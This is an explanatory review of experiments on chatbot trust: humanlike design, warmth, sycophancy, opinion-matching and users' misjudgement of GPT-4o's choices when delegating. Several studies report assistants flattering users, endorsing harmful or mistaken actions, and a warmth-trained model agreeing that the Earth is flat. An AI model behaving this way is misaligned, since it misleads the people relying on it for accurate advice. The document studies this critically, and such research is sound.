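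The first difference was what the researchers call design characteristics. The humanlike design had a human emoji and a name, "Alex" or a local equivalent. It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The second difference was sociability. The sociable chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable one was factual and task-focused.

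The humanlike design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. The version with both scored 0.39 points higher than the version with neither, which is the sum of the two separate effects. The table compares those two versions.

| Outcome | Most humanlike version compared with least |
|---|---|
| How human it seemed | 0.39 points higher out of 5 |
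| How competent, intelligent or conscious it seemed | No significant difference |
| How much users wrote to it | More (*d* = 0.25) |
| Points entrusted to it | No difference (*d* = 0.002) |

Users' own statements about how much they trusted the chatbot did not rise significantly either, when the researchers combined all six countries.

With about 600 people per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in points runs from a *d* of roughly −0.11 to 0.12. The design could therefore have raised or lowered average trust in the game only slightly.

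The increase in writing may be weak evidence of closeness. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' text describes it as a rise in the number of messages, but their chart shows message length. They attribute it to a feedback loop in which the humanlike chatbot wrote more and users answered at greater length. People tend to match the style of whoever they are talking to, so a company that measured trust by word count could easily overestimate it.

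### Why trust stayed the same

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not rise because the humanlike version seemed no more competent and no more aligned with users' goals. They draw on Manzini and colleagues' argument that justified trust depends on competence and alignment. The results for competence fit this explanation. They also fit the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, in which competence affected trust far more than warmth did.

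The evidence on alignment is weaker. The measures listed in the article include ratings of competence, warmth and morality, and three questions about trust, but no direct question about whether the chatbot shared the user's goals. The trust game comes closest to measuring this, but it would be circular to infer from the game that perceived alignment had not changed and then use that to explain its result.

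The instructions for the game may also have weakened any effect of the design. Participants read that the AI, like them, was motivated to maximize its points. Anyone who believed this had good reason to expect the AI to keep everything, even after a pleasant chat about cooking. Consumer assistants don't tell users what they are trying to maximize, so a friendly manner could have more influence on what users assume about their motives. The game is a good test of whether human-likeness overrides a stated conflict of interest, but a poorer test of whether it makes people less likely to suspect an unstated one.

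The least humanlike version may also have already seemed fairly human. All four versions used GPT-4o, which converses fluently whatever its instructions, and the least sociable one was factual rather than cold. Kadambi and colleagues found that most of warmth's effect on trust came from the difference between the coldest chatbot and the warmer ones. If people trust any reasonably fluent assistant about equally, adding a name, emojis or extra warmth would not raise trust much.

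The experiment also did not test the effect of the word "I". The article does not list pronouns among the features that varied or state whether every version used the first person. GPT-4o normally refers to itself as "I", so all four versions probably did, which would mean the experiment compared first-person assistants with each other.

People who found the chatbot more human did tend to trust it more, but as in the pronoun experiments, this may reflect differences between people.

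### How far the result extends

The null result applies most directly to short, casual conversations. Participants spent a few minutes discussing everyday topics, so they had little reason to need the chatbot's help or to wonder whose interests it served. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the effect could differ when people want medical advice, financial guidance or support in a crisis. They also warn that a voice might provoke a stronger reaction than text, and that months of use might strengthen or weaken the effects.

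They tested only one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current assistants are more capable and can carry out tasks as well as talk. A user who has seen an assistant handle a cancelled flight has better evidence of its competence and cooperation than one who has only chatted with it about recipes.

The team wrote an analysis plan before the second study but did not preregister it because of an upload problem. The lack of preregistration matters less for a null result than for a surprising positive finding.

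All four researchers did the work at Google Research, and three of them were still there at publication. Google sells its own assistant and would benefit if regulators saw humanlike design as harmless. The team published its data and code, so critics can check the analysis. But a few minutes of small talk is not enough to support the conclusion that risk is "not inherent to human-like design".

### Brazil and Japan

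The averages could hide opposite reactions in different countries. In Brazil, the humanlike treatment made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a potential friend, and they reported more trust in it. In Japan, people who used the version with the humanlike design but without the extra sociability reported less trust than those who used the plainest version, and were less willing to use the chatbot again and less likely to see it as a friend.

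These patterns are exploratory and need replication. Each version had only about 100 users per country, which is enough to reliably detect a *d* of about 0.4 but not a small effect. Nine measures of trust and engagement, three humanlike versions and six countries also allow 162 comparisons with the plainest version. If the design had no effect anywhere, about eight would still be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

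The Japanese result also concerns only a chatbot with a human name, a casual style and little warmth, so it doesn't show that Japanese users dislike humanlike assistants in general. The casual style may have seemed impolite without warmth, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

A general reluctance to cooperate with machines seems unlikely to explain the Japanese result. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States who had each played a one-round trust game or prisoner's dilemma with either a human or an AI. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI as much as with humans, while the Americans cooperated with AI less. If both Japanese results hold up, people in Japan may be willing to cooperate with an AI but still dislike one that acts too casually.

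### Cooperation games with language models

In most earlier studies, people cooperated less with machines than with each other, a gap that researchers call the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model with a suitable persona could close it in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. They recruited 1,152 people, mostly university students in China, to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Players changed partners every round and exchanged messages before each choice. Half the participants knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

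The machines were GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. The cooperative agents aimed to help their human partner, and the selfish ones aimed only to maximize their own points. The fair agents considered both players' results but gave slightly more weight to their own. The researchers did not tell any agent when to cooperate or whether to keep promises.

Participants who knew what they were playing with cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other humans. They cooperated less with selfish agents (a *d* of about 0.97 below the human level) and, more surprisingly, with cooperative agents (0.52 below), which almost always cooperated and kept their promises.

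Distrust of the cooperative agents does not explain this, since participants rated both the cooperative and the fair agents as more trustworthy, likable, cooperative and fair than participants in the human group rated their human partners. Yet they broke their promises to both kinds of agent more often than people broke promises to other humans. Most likely, some of them saw a reliably helpful machine as an easy source of points. A player can only exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, so low cooperation with a machine can be a sign of high trust in it.

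Wang and colleagues think the fair agents succeeded because they behaved more like people, who cooperate but stop if others take advantage of them. The fair agents occasionally broke promises, and people cooperated most with agents that broke them occasionally rather than never or often. This is a correlation across agents with different personas, so it doesn't show that breaking a promise would help any particular agent. Participants met a new partner each round, but after a few rounds they could learn how the machines in their group tended to play.

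The personas changed what the agents did as well as how human they sounded. All three types could hold a fluent conversation and reach agreements, so fluency was not enough to close the gap. Making the tone friendlier without changing the decisions might have had no effect. Wang and colleagues note that earlier attempts to close the gap with humanlike faces or emotional displays had achieved little. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) likewise improved GPT-4's coordination by changing how it reasoned about the other player.

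An earlier experiment, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), also found that the partner's conduct mattered. About 60% to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their human or AI partner did the same. Participants cooperated more with a cooperative AI than with an uncooperative human.

It also matters whether people know that a machine is making the decision. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. That participant received the money either way, so people could not hold back on the grounds that a machine has no use for money. In a trust game with a yes-or-no choice, people trusted their partner 74% of the time when a human decided and 62% when ChatGPT did. In the prisoner's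 dilemma, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. Participants gave separate answers for a human and for ChatGPT, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than in ordinary life.

When participants didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did toward a human, even though they expected many people to hand their decisions to ChatGPT. The gap therefore appeared only when participants were told that a machine was deciding.

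Dvorak and colleagues also tried to make ChatGPT better represent the player it was deciding for. That player answered seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT made choices to match. Participants thought the personalized decisions were somewhat closer to the player's own (1.9 instead of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4), but they were no more generous or cooperative toward the personalized ChatGPT. The personalization used the other player's preferences, not the participant's, and there was no conversation in which ChatGPT could have seemed warm.

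A label can also raise expectations that the machine then fails to meet. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and at first cooperated more with a partner described as a language model than with one described as a rule-based AI. Cooperation declined as the partner defected, dropping sharply after round 15. When asked about betrayal, 83% condemned it more strongly in a language model, citing its apparent intentions. People who credit an assistant with good intentions may also blame it more when it lets them down, so the impression that raises trust at first could make trust harder to recover later.

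## How agreement and flattery affect trust

Players in a money game can infer a partner's goals from how it divides the points. People who ask an assistant for advice rarely have such clear evidence, so they judge its goals by how it treats them and may take agreement as a sign that it is on their side. Experiments show fairly consistently that people trust an assistant less when it opposes them. It is less clear whether more flattery increases trust, or whether that trust changes what people do.

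### Why agreement can look like loyalty

Among people, agreement is a reasonable clue to loyalty, because friends usually want for us what we want for ourselves. It can also be a clue to competence. Suppose the traveller is 80% sure that the Miramar is the better hotel, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be an expert, which picks the better hotel 90% of the time, or a novice, which picks at random. An expert would agree with the traveller 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a novice 50% of the time. The traveller should therefore raise the probability that the assistant is an expert from 50% to about 60% if it agrees, and lower that probability to about 34% if it disagrees.

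This reasoning fails if the assistant would have agreed with either choice. Its agreement then gives the traveller no evidence about the hotels or the assistant's ability, but the traveller can't tell this from the conversation.

Users often fail to notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, perhaps because people treated their own opinions as neutral. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. Five of the 24 participants noticed slight differences but attributed them to features such as tone, formatting or depth of explanation.

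### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. For the Reddit conflicts in the table below, the models could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong. GPT-4o, one of the 11 models, labelled the replies to the other two kinds of message, and those rates leave out replies that took no explicit position on the user's action.

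| What the user described | Human advisers who endorsed it | Models that endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| A general request for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| A conflict in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| A harmful, deceptive or illegal action | – | 47% |

The paper gives the gap for general advice as "48%". This appears to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart measures the gap from the human rate of 39%, and the table treats it that way. The 0% is by design, because the team selected posts that the Reddit community had condemned.

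In an example quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit may be an unfair comparison because its users are expected to be argumentative. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used crowd workers' judgements instead. Maier and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which AI and human advisers discussed the same decision with similar instructions. The AI affirmed the user's plans, openly or by building on them, in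 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans.

Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones are not obviously more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

### What agreement does after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. The table shows how the approving chatbot changed people's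 answers in these live conversations, compared with the disapproving one.

| Outcome | Difference in points | Difference in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7) | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends (1–7) | −0.49 | −10% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals (0–7) | +0.45 | +9% |
| Trust in its performance (0–7) | +0.43 | +8% |
| Willingness to use it again (1–7) | +0.61 | +13% |

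The effects on how people saw the conflict were larger when it was imagined, with their belief that they were in the right rising by up to 62%. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to address the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

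According to the study's 2025 preprint, the questions about morals covered whether the chatbot was truthful, considerate, genuine and full of goodwill. They therefore combine benevolence trust with integrity, and none covered whose interests the chatbot served. Participants often called both the approving and the disapproving chatbot "objective" or "fair", at about the same rate, so taking the user's side did not make the chatbot seem less neutral. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, approval had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. However, the researchers did not vary objectivity, and people who liked the verdict may have been more willing to call the adviser objective.

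The experiments compared two extremes, an approving chatbot and a disapproving one. The disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most advisers would be. The experiments had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Approval may therefore have raised trust, or disapproval may have lowered it. We also don't know who was at fault in the situations discussed in the live conversations, so some of the people who became more convinced they were right may have been right.

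In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the replies. A warm, casual style made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, but it did change how agreement affected trust in the adviser's morals. The published coefficients imply that agreement raised this trust by about 0.6 points when the style was neutral and hardly at all when it was warm, though this difference was only just significant.

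Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found in a 2025 experiment with 224 people that sycophancy made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it. This may be because an assistant that is friendly and also agrees with everything reminds people of a salesperson. Conlon and Schwardmann report that, in Sun and Wang's work, agreement without flattery did raise trust.

### Why warmth can be a misleading sign

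Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warmth can affect what an assistant recommends, so a friendly manner may mislead users. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

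The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 for trivia. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

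The gap between warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model answers that it is a sphere, while the warm model sympathizes and then agrees that it is flat.

Retraining a model can damage it whatever the goal, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, so a company that relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

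Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest two possible reasons. People often soften or withhold hard truths to be kind, and models learn from what people write. The people who rate answers during training may also reward warmth over correctness.

Warmth may therefore mislead users most when they most need correcting. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted a warmer chatbot slightly more. If a company produced that warmth by training, a sad user with a mistaken belief might trust the assistant slightly more while getting worse answers. But a warm tone doesn't reliably indicate bad advice. Accuracy fell by a smaller and less consistent amount when models were instructed to be warm than when they were trained to be, and a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together. The accuracy tests involved no users, so they can't show how many people would have believed the errors.

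### Chatbots that share or oppose the user's opinions

An assistant can agree with a user without flattering them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a GPT-5 chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. The more strongly people had supported a position beforehand, the more they trusted a chatbot that argued for it (a correlation of 0.29).

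The researchers also made the chatbot sound extroverted or introverted, but matching the user's personality did not increase trust. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did. The chatbot's position mattered more than its resemblance to the user.

Agreeing with users may raise their trust less than opposing them lowers it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), about 80 people talked to a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or stayed balanced. Trust averaged 5.2 for the reinforcing chatbot and 4.6 for the opposing one. The balanced chatbot did at least as well as either, with an average of 5.5.

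Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found the same penalty. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one and three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the four versions. They trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one and found it less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. The study may have missed small differences, since about 50 people used each version in each task, or the ordinary version may already have been as agreeable as people wanted.

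Obvious flattery can make people think less of an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic version of their chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found almost no correlation between trust and how uncritically a chatbot seemed to agree. Chatbots that seemed obsequious were trusted less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those that seemed excited were trusted more (0.24 and 0.25). One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* said that constant agreement made them sceptical and that they would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

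A chatbot that opposes people's values might also push them further from its position, which is called a backfire effect. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported this in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, an experiment with 336 Americans. Participants said how much the United States should spend on defence, talked to a chatbot that argued for less spending, argued for more or stayed neutral, and then answered again.

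| Group and direction of change | Chatbot for less spending | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot for more spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives who moved toward more | 34% | 26% | 48% |
| Conservatives who moved toward less | 23% | 17% | 12% |
| Liberals who moved toward more | 11% | 13% | 37% |
| Liberals who moved toward less | 35% | 13% | 11% |

Wise and colleagues emphasize that 34% of conservatives wanted more spending after a chatbot had argued for less. But 26% did so after the neutral chatbot, and with 35 people in each group the difference is three people. They also say that over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that argued for more spending. Those liberals had kept their original answer, and only 7 of 62 moved the opposite way, a slightly smaller share than after the neutral chatbot. Some individuals moved away from the chatbot's position, but the numbers don't show that its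 arguments caused this, and on average people moved in the direction it argued for.

### Whether trust ratings reveal influence

If agreement makes people trust an assistant, it might also give the assistant more influence over them. Maier and colleagues tested this by entering participants in a lottery with a £97 prize and asking how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

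| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Perceived sycophancy (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The difference in trust was large (*d* = 0.92), and the trust questions included whether the adviser was "loyal to me", which few other studies ask. Yet donations did not differ significantly. This is fairly weak evidence of no effect, because the data are compatible with the AI having lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. But there was no sign that the more trusted adviser influenced donations more than the less trusted one.

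Much of the trust probably had little to do with agreement. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65, and it gave more facts and reasons. Among people with an AI adviser, trust correlated at 0.80 with how rational the adviser seemed and at only 0.22 with how sycophantic it seemed. The trust score averaged the loyalty question with others about honesty and competence, so the higher score may mostly reflect trust in the adviser's competence.

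A sycophantic adviser may also leave decisions unchanged by agreeing with what the person already planned. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Comparing average donations would not detect an adviser that confirmed each person's first idea.

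Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning before each of ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. In 30 different tasks, an ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. A more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts.

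Other experiments show that people's ratings of an AI are a poor guide to how much it influences them. Eder and colleagues found that people considered a chatbot more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of that change may be a statistical artefact, since people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, yet it affected their view of the conflict just as much.

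In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warned some of 2,610 participants that a chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (*d* of −0.16 to −0.18) but did not significantly lower participants' belief that they were in the right (−0.08 to −0.09). The second effect could still be as large as the first, because its confidence intervals extend to about −0.20, so the experiment is only modest evidence that the warning reduced trust but not influence.

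Users' ratings of an assistant and its influence on their opinions may diverge because they depend on different parts of an answer. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made conversations with a sycophantic chatbot more enjoyable, whereas a one-sided choice of facts made people's opinions more extreme. If so, an assistant that stopped complimenting users could lose some of its appeal but remain just as influential. A trust questionnaire would then record an improvement, even though users were still hearing only the facts that supported their views.

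## Whether users overestimate how far an assistant shares their preferences

Users' predictions of an assistant's choices can show whether they are right about it, which trust ratings can't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) collected such predictions for GPT-4o. People expected its choices to be much closer to their own, and to those of people in general, than they were. Nobody in the experiment talked to an assistant, so these errors can arise without a friendly manner or first-person language.

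### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

In January 2025, 300 American adults made nine choices for real money, in tokens worth a tenth of a US cent each. They decided how much to bet on two gambles, how much they would need to be paid to wait an extra month, and how much to give to a stranger under four sets of rules. They also played a prisoner's dilemma and a guessing game won by whoever picks the number closest to two-thirds of the average.

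The participants then learned that an AI chatbot had answered the same questions on a user's behalf. They read its instructions, which described it as a helpful assistant answering for a busy user who might receive tokens depending on the answer. They predicted the chatbot's average answer to each question and earned 100 tokens for every prediction within 10% of the correct figure. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but He and colleagues did not tell participants which model it was.

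He and colleagues preregistered this measure of how accurate the group's predictions were:

accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

P is the average prediction, Y is the AI's average choice and X is the average human choice. The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, regardless of which number is larger. Accuracy is 1 if the average prediction equals the AI's average choice, 0 if it equals the average human choice, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both.

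For example, participants who had 100 tokens gave away 27.27 on average and predicted that the AI would give away 31.68, but it gave away 48.94. Their prediction was 4.41 tokens above their own average and 17.26 below the AI's choice, so they anticipated about a fifth of the gap between themselves and the AI (an accuracy of 0.20).

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Accuracy |
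|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Bet part of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
| Give away part of 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Give away part of 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 |
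| Give away part of 100 tokens; the recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Give away part of 100 tokens; the recipient gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average (0–100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the average prediction was always much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He et al. call this *anthropomorphic projection*. They did not measure whether participants attributed feelings or a personality to the AI, so the term describes only a pattern in the predictions.

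The measure can make predictions look better than they were because it ignores direction. In the first gamble, GPT-4o bet less than people did, but people predicted that it would bet more. Their predictions still scored 0.15 for accuracy, although they anticipated none of the real difference.

Some of the predictions may also reflect guesswork. A person with no idea what an AI would do might choose the middle of the scale, and four of the nine average predictions were close to it (the second gamble, the delayed payment, the prisoner's dilemma and the guessing game). The average human choice in these problems was also near the middle, except perhaps for the delayed payment, so guesswork and projection would produce similar predictions. The four sharing problems are better evidence of projection, because people predicted that the AI would give away about 30% of the tokens, which is well below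 the middle and close to what they gave away themselves.

### Expecting the AI to choose as you would

People's predictions also varied with their own choices, a pattern that He and colleagues call *self-projection*. For each problem, the researchers estimated how much a person's prediction rose when that person's own choice rose by one unit. These slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. A slope of 0 would mean that predictions were unrelated to people's own choices, and a slope of 1 would mean that a one-unit difference in choices went with a one-unit difference in predictions.

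Suppose Ana gives away 50 of her 100 tokens and Ben keeps all of his. The slope for this problem was 0.35, so Ana's prediction for the AI would typically be about 17 tokens higher than Ben's. Both are predicting the same number, so at least one of them must be wrong. The smallest slope, 0.15, came from the prisoner's dilemma, where people who cooperated predicted 15 percentage points more cooperation from the AI than people who defected.

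To check whether participants were just repeating remembered answers, He and colleagues asked them to predict the AI's choice in a problem they had not faced themselves, how much of 200 tokens to give away. People who had been more generous in the other sharing problems predicted a more generous AI, while participants' choices about risk were much less closely related to their predictions. This suggests that people project a trait, such as generosity, and not just a remembered number. The explanation fits the guessing game less well, because a person who picks 50 and predicts 50 may not have worked out the strategy.

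People make the same kind of error about each other. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices. The slopes for these predictions ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, and the slopes for AI were on average 87% as large. Self-projection therefore doesn't seem to depend on anything special about AI. It may even be reasonable for someone with little other information, because a person's own choice is some evidence of what people choose.

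The second group's average predictions were much more accurate. Its members gave away 20 of 100 tokens on average and predicted that others would give 24, about 4 too many. The first group also predicted that the AI would give about 4 more tokens than they themselves gave. The groups differed in age and generosity, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people made almost no allowance for the fact that they were predicting an AI.

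Experience with AI did not seem to help. People who used AI at least two days a week had slopes about 0.06 lower than the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who had used a text chatbot had slightly steeper slopes than people who never had. Frequent users and paying subscribers were no more accurate. Most of them had probably used AI to write or look things up, which reveals little about how it would gamble or share money. Experience delegating such choices to AI might help more.

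### How misjudging an AI leads to bad delegation

The two kinds of projection matter in practice if they affect what people hand over to an AI. He and colleagues combine them in a simple model of what a user expects:

expected AI choice = average person's choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average person's choice) + *ρ* × (own choice − average person's choice)

Here *r* is the share of the AI's difference from people that the user anticipates, and *ρ* is the strength of self-projection. A user who judged the AI correctly would have an *r* of 1 and a *ρ* of 0. In the 100-token problem, *r* was about 0.20 and *ρ* about 0.35. Ana, who gives away 50 tokens, would expect the AI to give away about 40. Ben, who gives away none, would expect about 22. The AI actually gave away 49, so if Ben let it choose for him, he would lose more than twice as much as he expected.

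People's expectations were pulled toward what people choose on average, as well as toward their own choice and the AI's real one. If people had only averaged their own choice with the AI's, *r* and *ρ* would have added up to 1, but the estimates added up to about 0.6 at most.

In the model, the user then has three options. The user can study the problem, which takes effort but leads to the right choice, or save that effort by making a default choice or delegating to the AI. The loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the best choice for the user, so an error of 2 produces a loss of 4.

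Suppose the AI's error is 2, the user perceives 15% of it, and choosing by default leads to an average loss of 1. The user perceives an error of 0.3, so they expect to lose only 0.3², or 0.09, by delegating. The true loss is 2², or 4. A user who knew this would never delegate, because the default loses only 1 on average, but the mistaken user delegates unless studying the problem takes effort equivalent to a loss of less than 0.09.

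Such a user can be worse off with a somewhat better AI than with a bad one. The table shows what happens as the AI improves if the user still perceives 15% of its error and finds that studying the problem takes too much effort.

| AI's error | Loss the user expects from delegating | True loss from delegating | What the user does | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.10 | 49 | Chooses by default | 1 |
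| 6 | 0.81 | 36 | Delegates | 36 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 4 | Delegates | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | Delegates | 0.25 |

When the AI's error is 7, even this user notices that it is too far off and doesn't delegate. When the error falls to 6, the user delegates because doing so looks better than the default, and their loss rises from 1 to 36. Reducing the error further lowers the loss, but the user is worse off than without the AI until the error falls below 1.

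Self-projection can cause a similar mistake even if the AI chooses perfectly for the average person. Suppose *ρ* is 0.4 and Ana's ideal choice is 1.5 away from the average. She thinks the AI will move 40% of the way toward her, leaving an error of 0.9 and a loss of 0.81 (the error squared). She therefore delegates, but actually loses 2.25. Ben's ideal choice is 2 away from the average, so he expects to lose 1.44, rejects the AI and loses 1 by choosing by default. Ben does better than Ana because his tastes are unusual enough for him to see that the AI doesn't share them.

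These examples assume that users never learn from the results. Someone who lost 36 when they expected to lose 0.81 would probably stop delegating if they could see the loss. They might not see it when an assistant chooses a pension or an insurance policy, because the results take years to appear and the user never learns how the alternative would have turned out. The model also assumes that people perceive a fixed share of the error, but larger errors may be easier to notice.

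People who overestimate an AI's alignment may also tell it too much. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a medical case in which someone decides which patient facts to reveal to an AI before it predicts who needs treatment. More information makes an aligned AI more useful but lets a misaligned one do more harm, so the right amount to reveal depends on how likely the AI is to be aligned.

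### Why similarity is different from loyalty

An AI that chooses differently from its user may still serve the user's interests. In He and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player earned 10 more tokens by defecting, whatever the other player did. People expected the AI to cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time. They had overestimated its similarity to people, but its more frequent defection earned the user more tokens.

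It might still have disappointed many users. Since 57% of participants cooperated when they chose for themselves, some would presumably have wanted an AI to cooperate on their behalf, even at a cost of 10 tokens. A loyal assistant would have to consider that a user's interests can include more than money.

In the sharing problems, by contrast, GPT-4o gave away more of the user's money than people expected. When the recipient received double the amount given, it gave away 64 of the user's 100 tokens, about twice what people predicted. A user who cared only about their own earnings would have reason to complain, although the money went to another participant and not to OpenAI or, as in sponsored advice, to an advertiser. The instructions didn't include how generous the user was, so GPT-4o couldn't match an individual's wishes.

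In the problem about waiting, people wanted about 300 tokens in 60 days to give up 150 in 30 days, whereas GPT-4o accepted 175. If the later payment were 200 tokens, GPT-4o would choose it on behalf of a typical participant, who wouldn't consider it worth the wait. That choice would be poorly aligned with the user even though nobody else would gain or lose from it.

GPT-4o's sharing was close to what people say is right but far from what they did. It gave away 49% of the 100 tokens, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes an equal split as the social norm in this kind of game. Users who want an assistant to act as they do might therefore judge the same choice differently from users who want it to act as they think they should.

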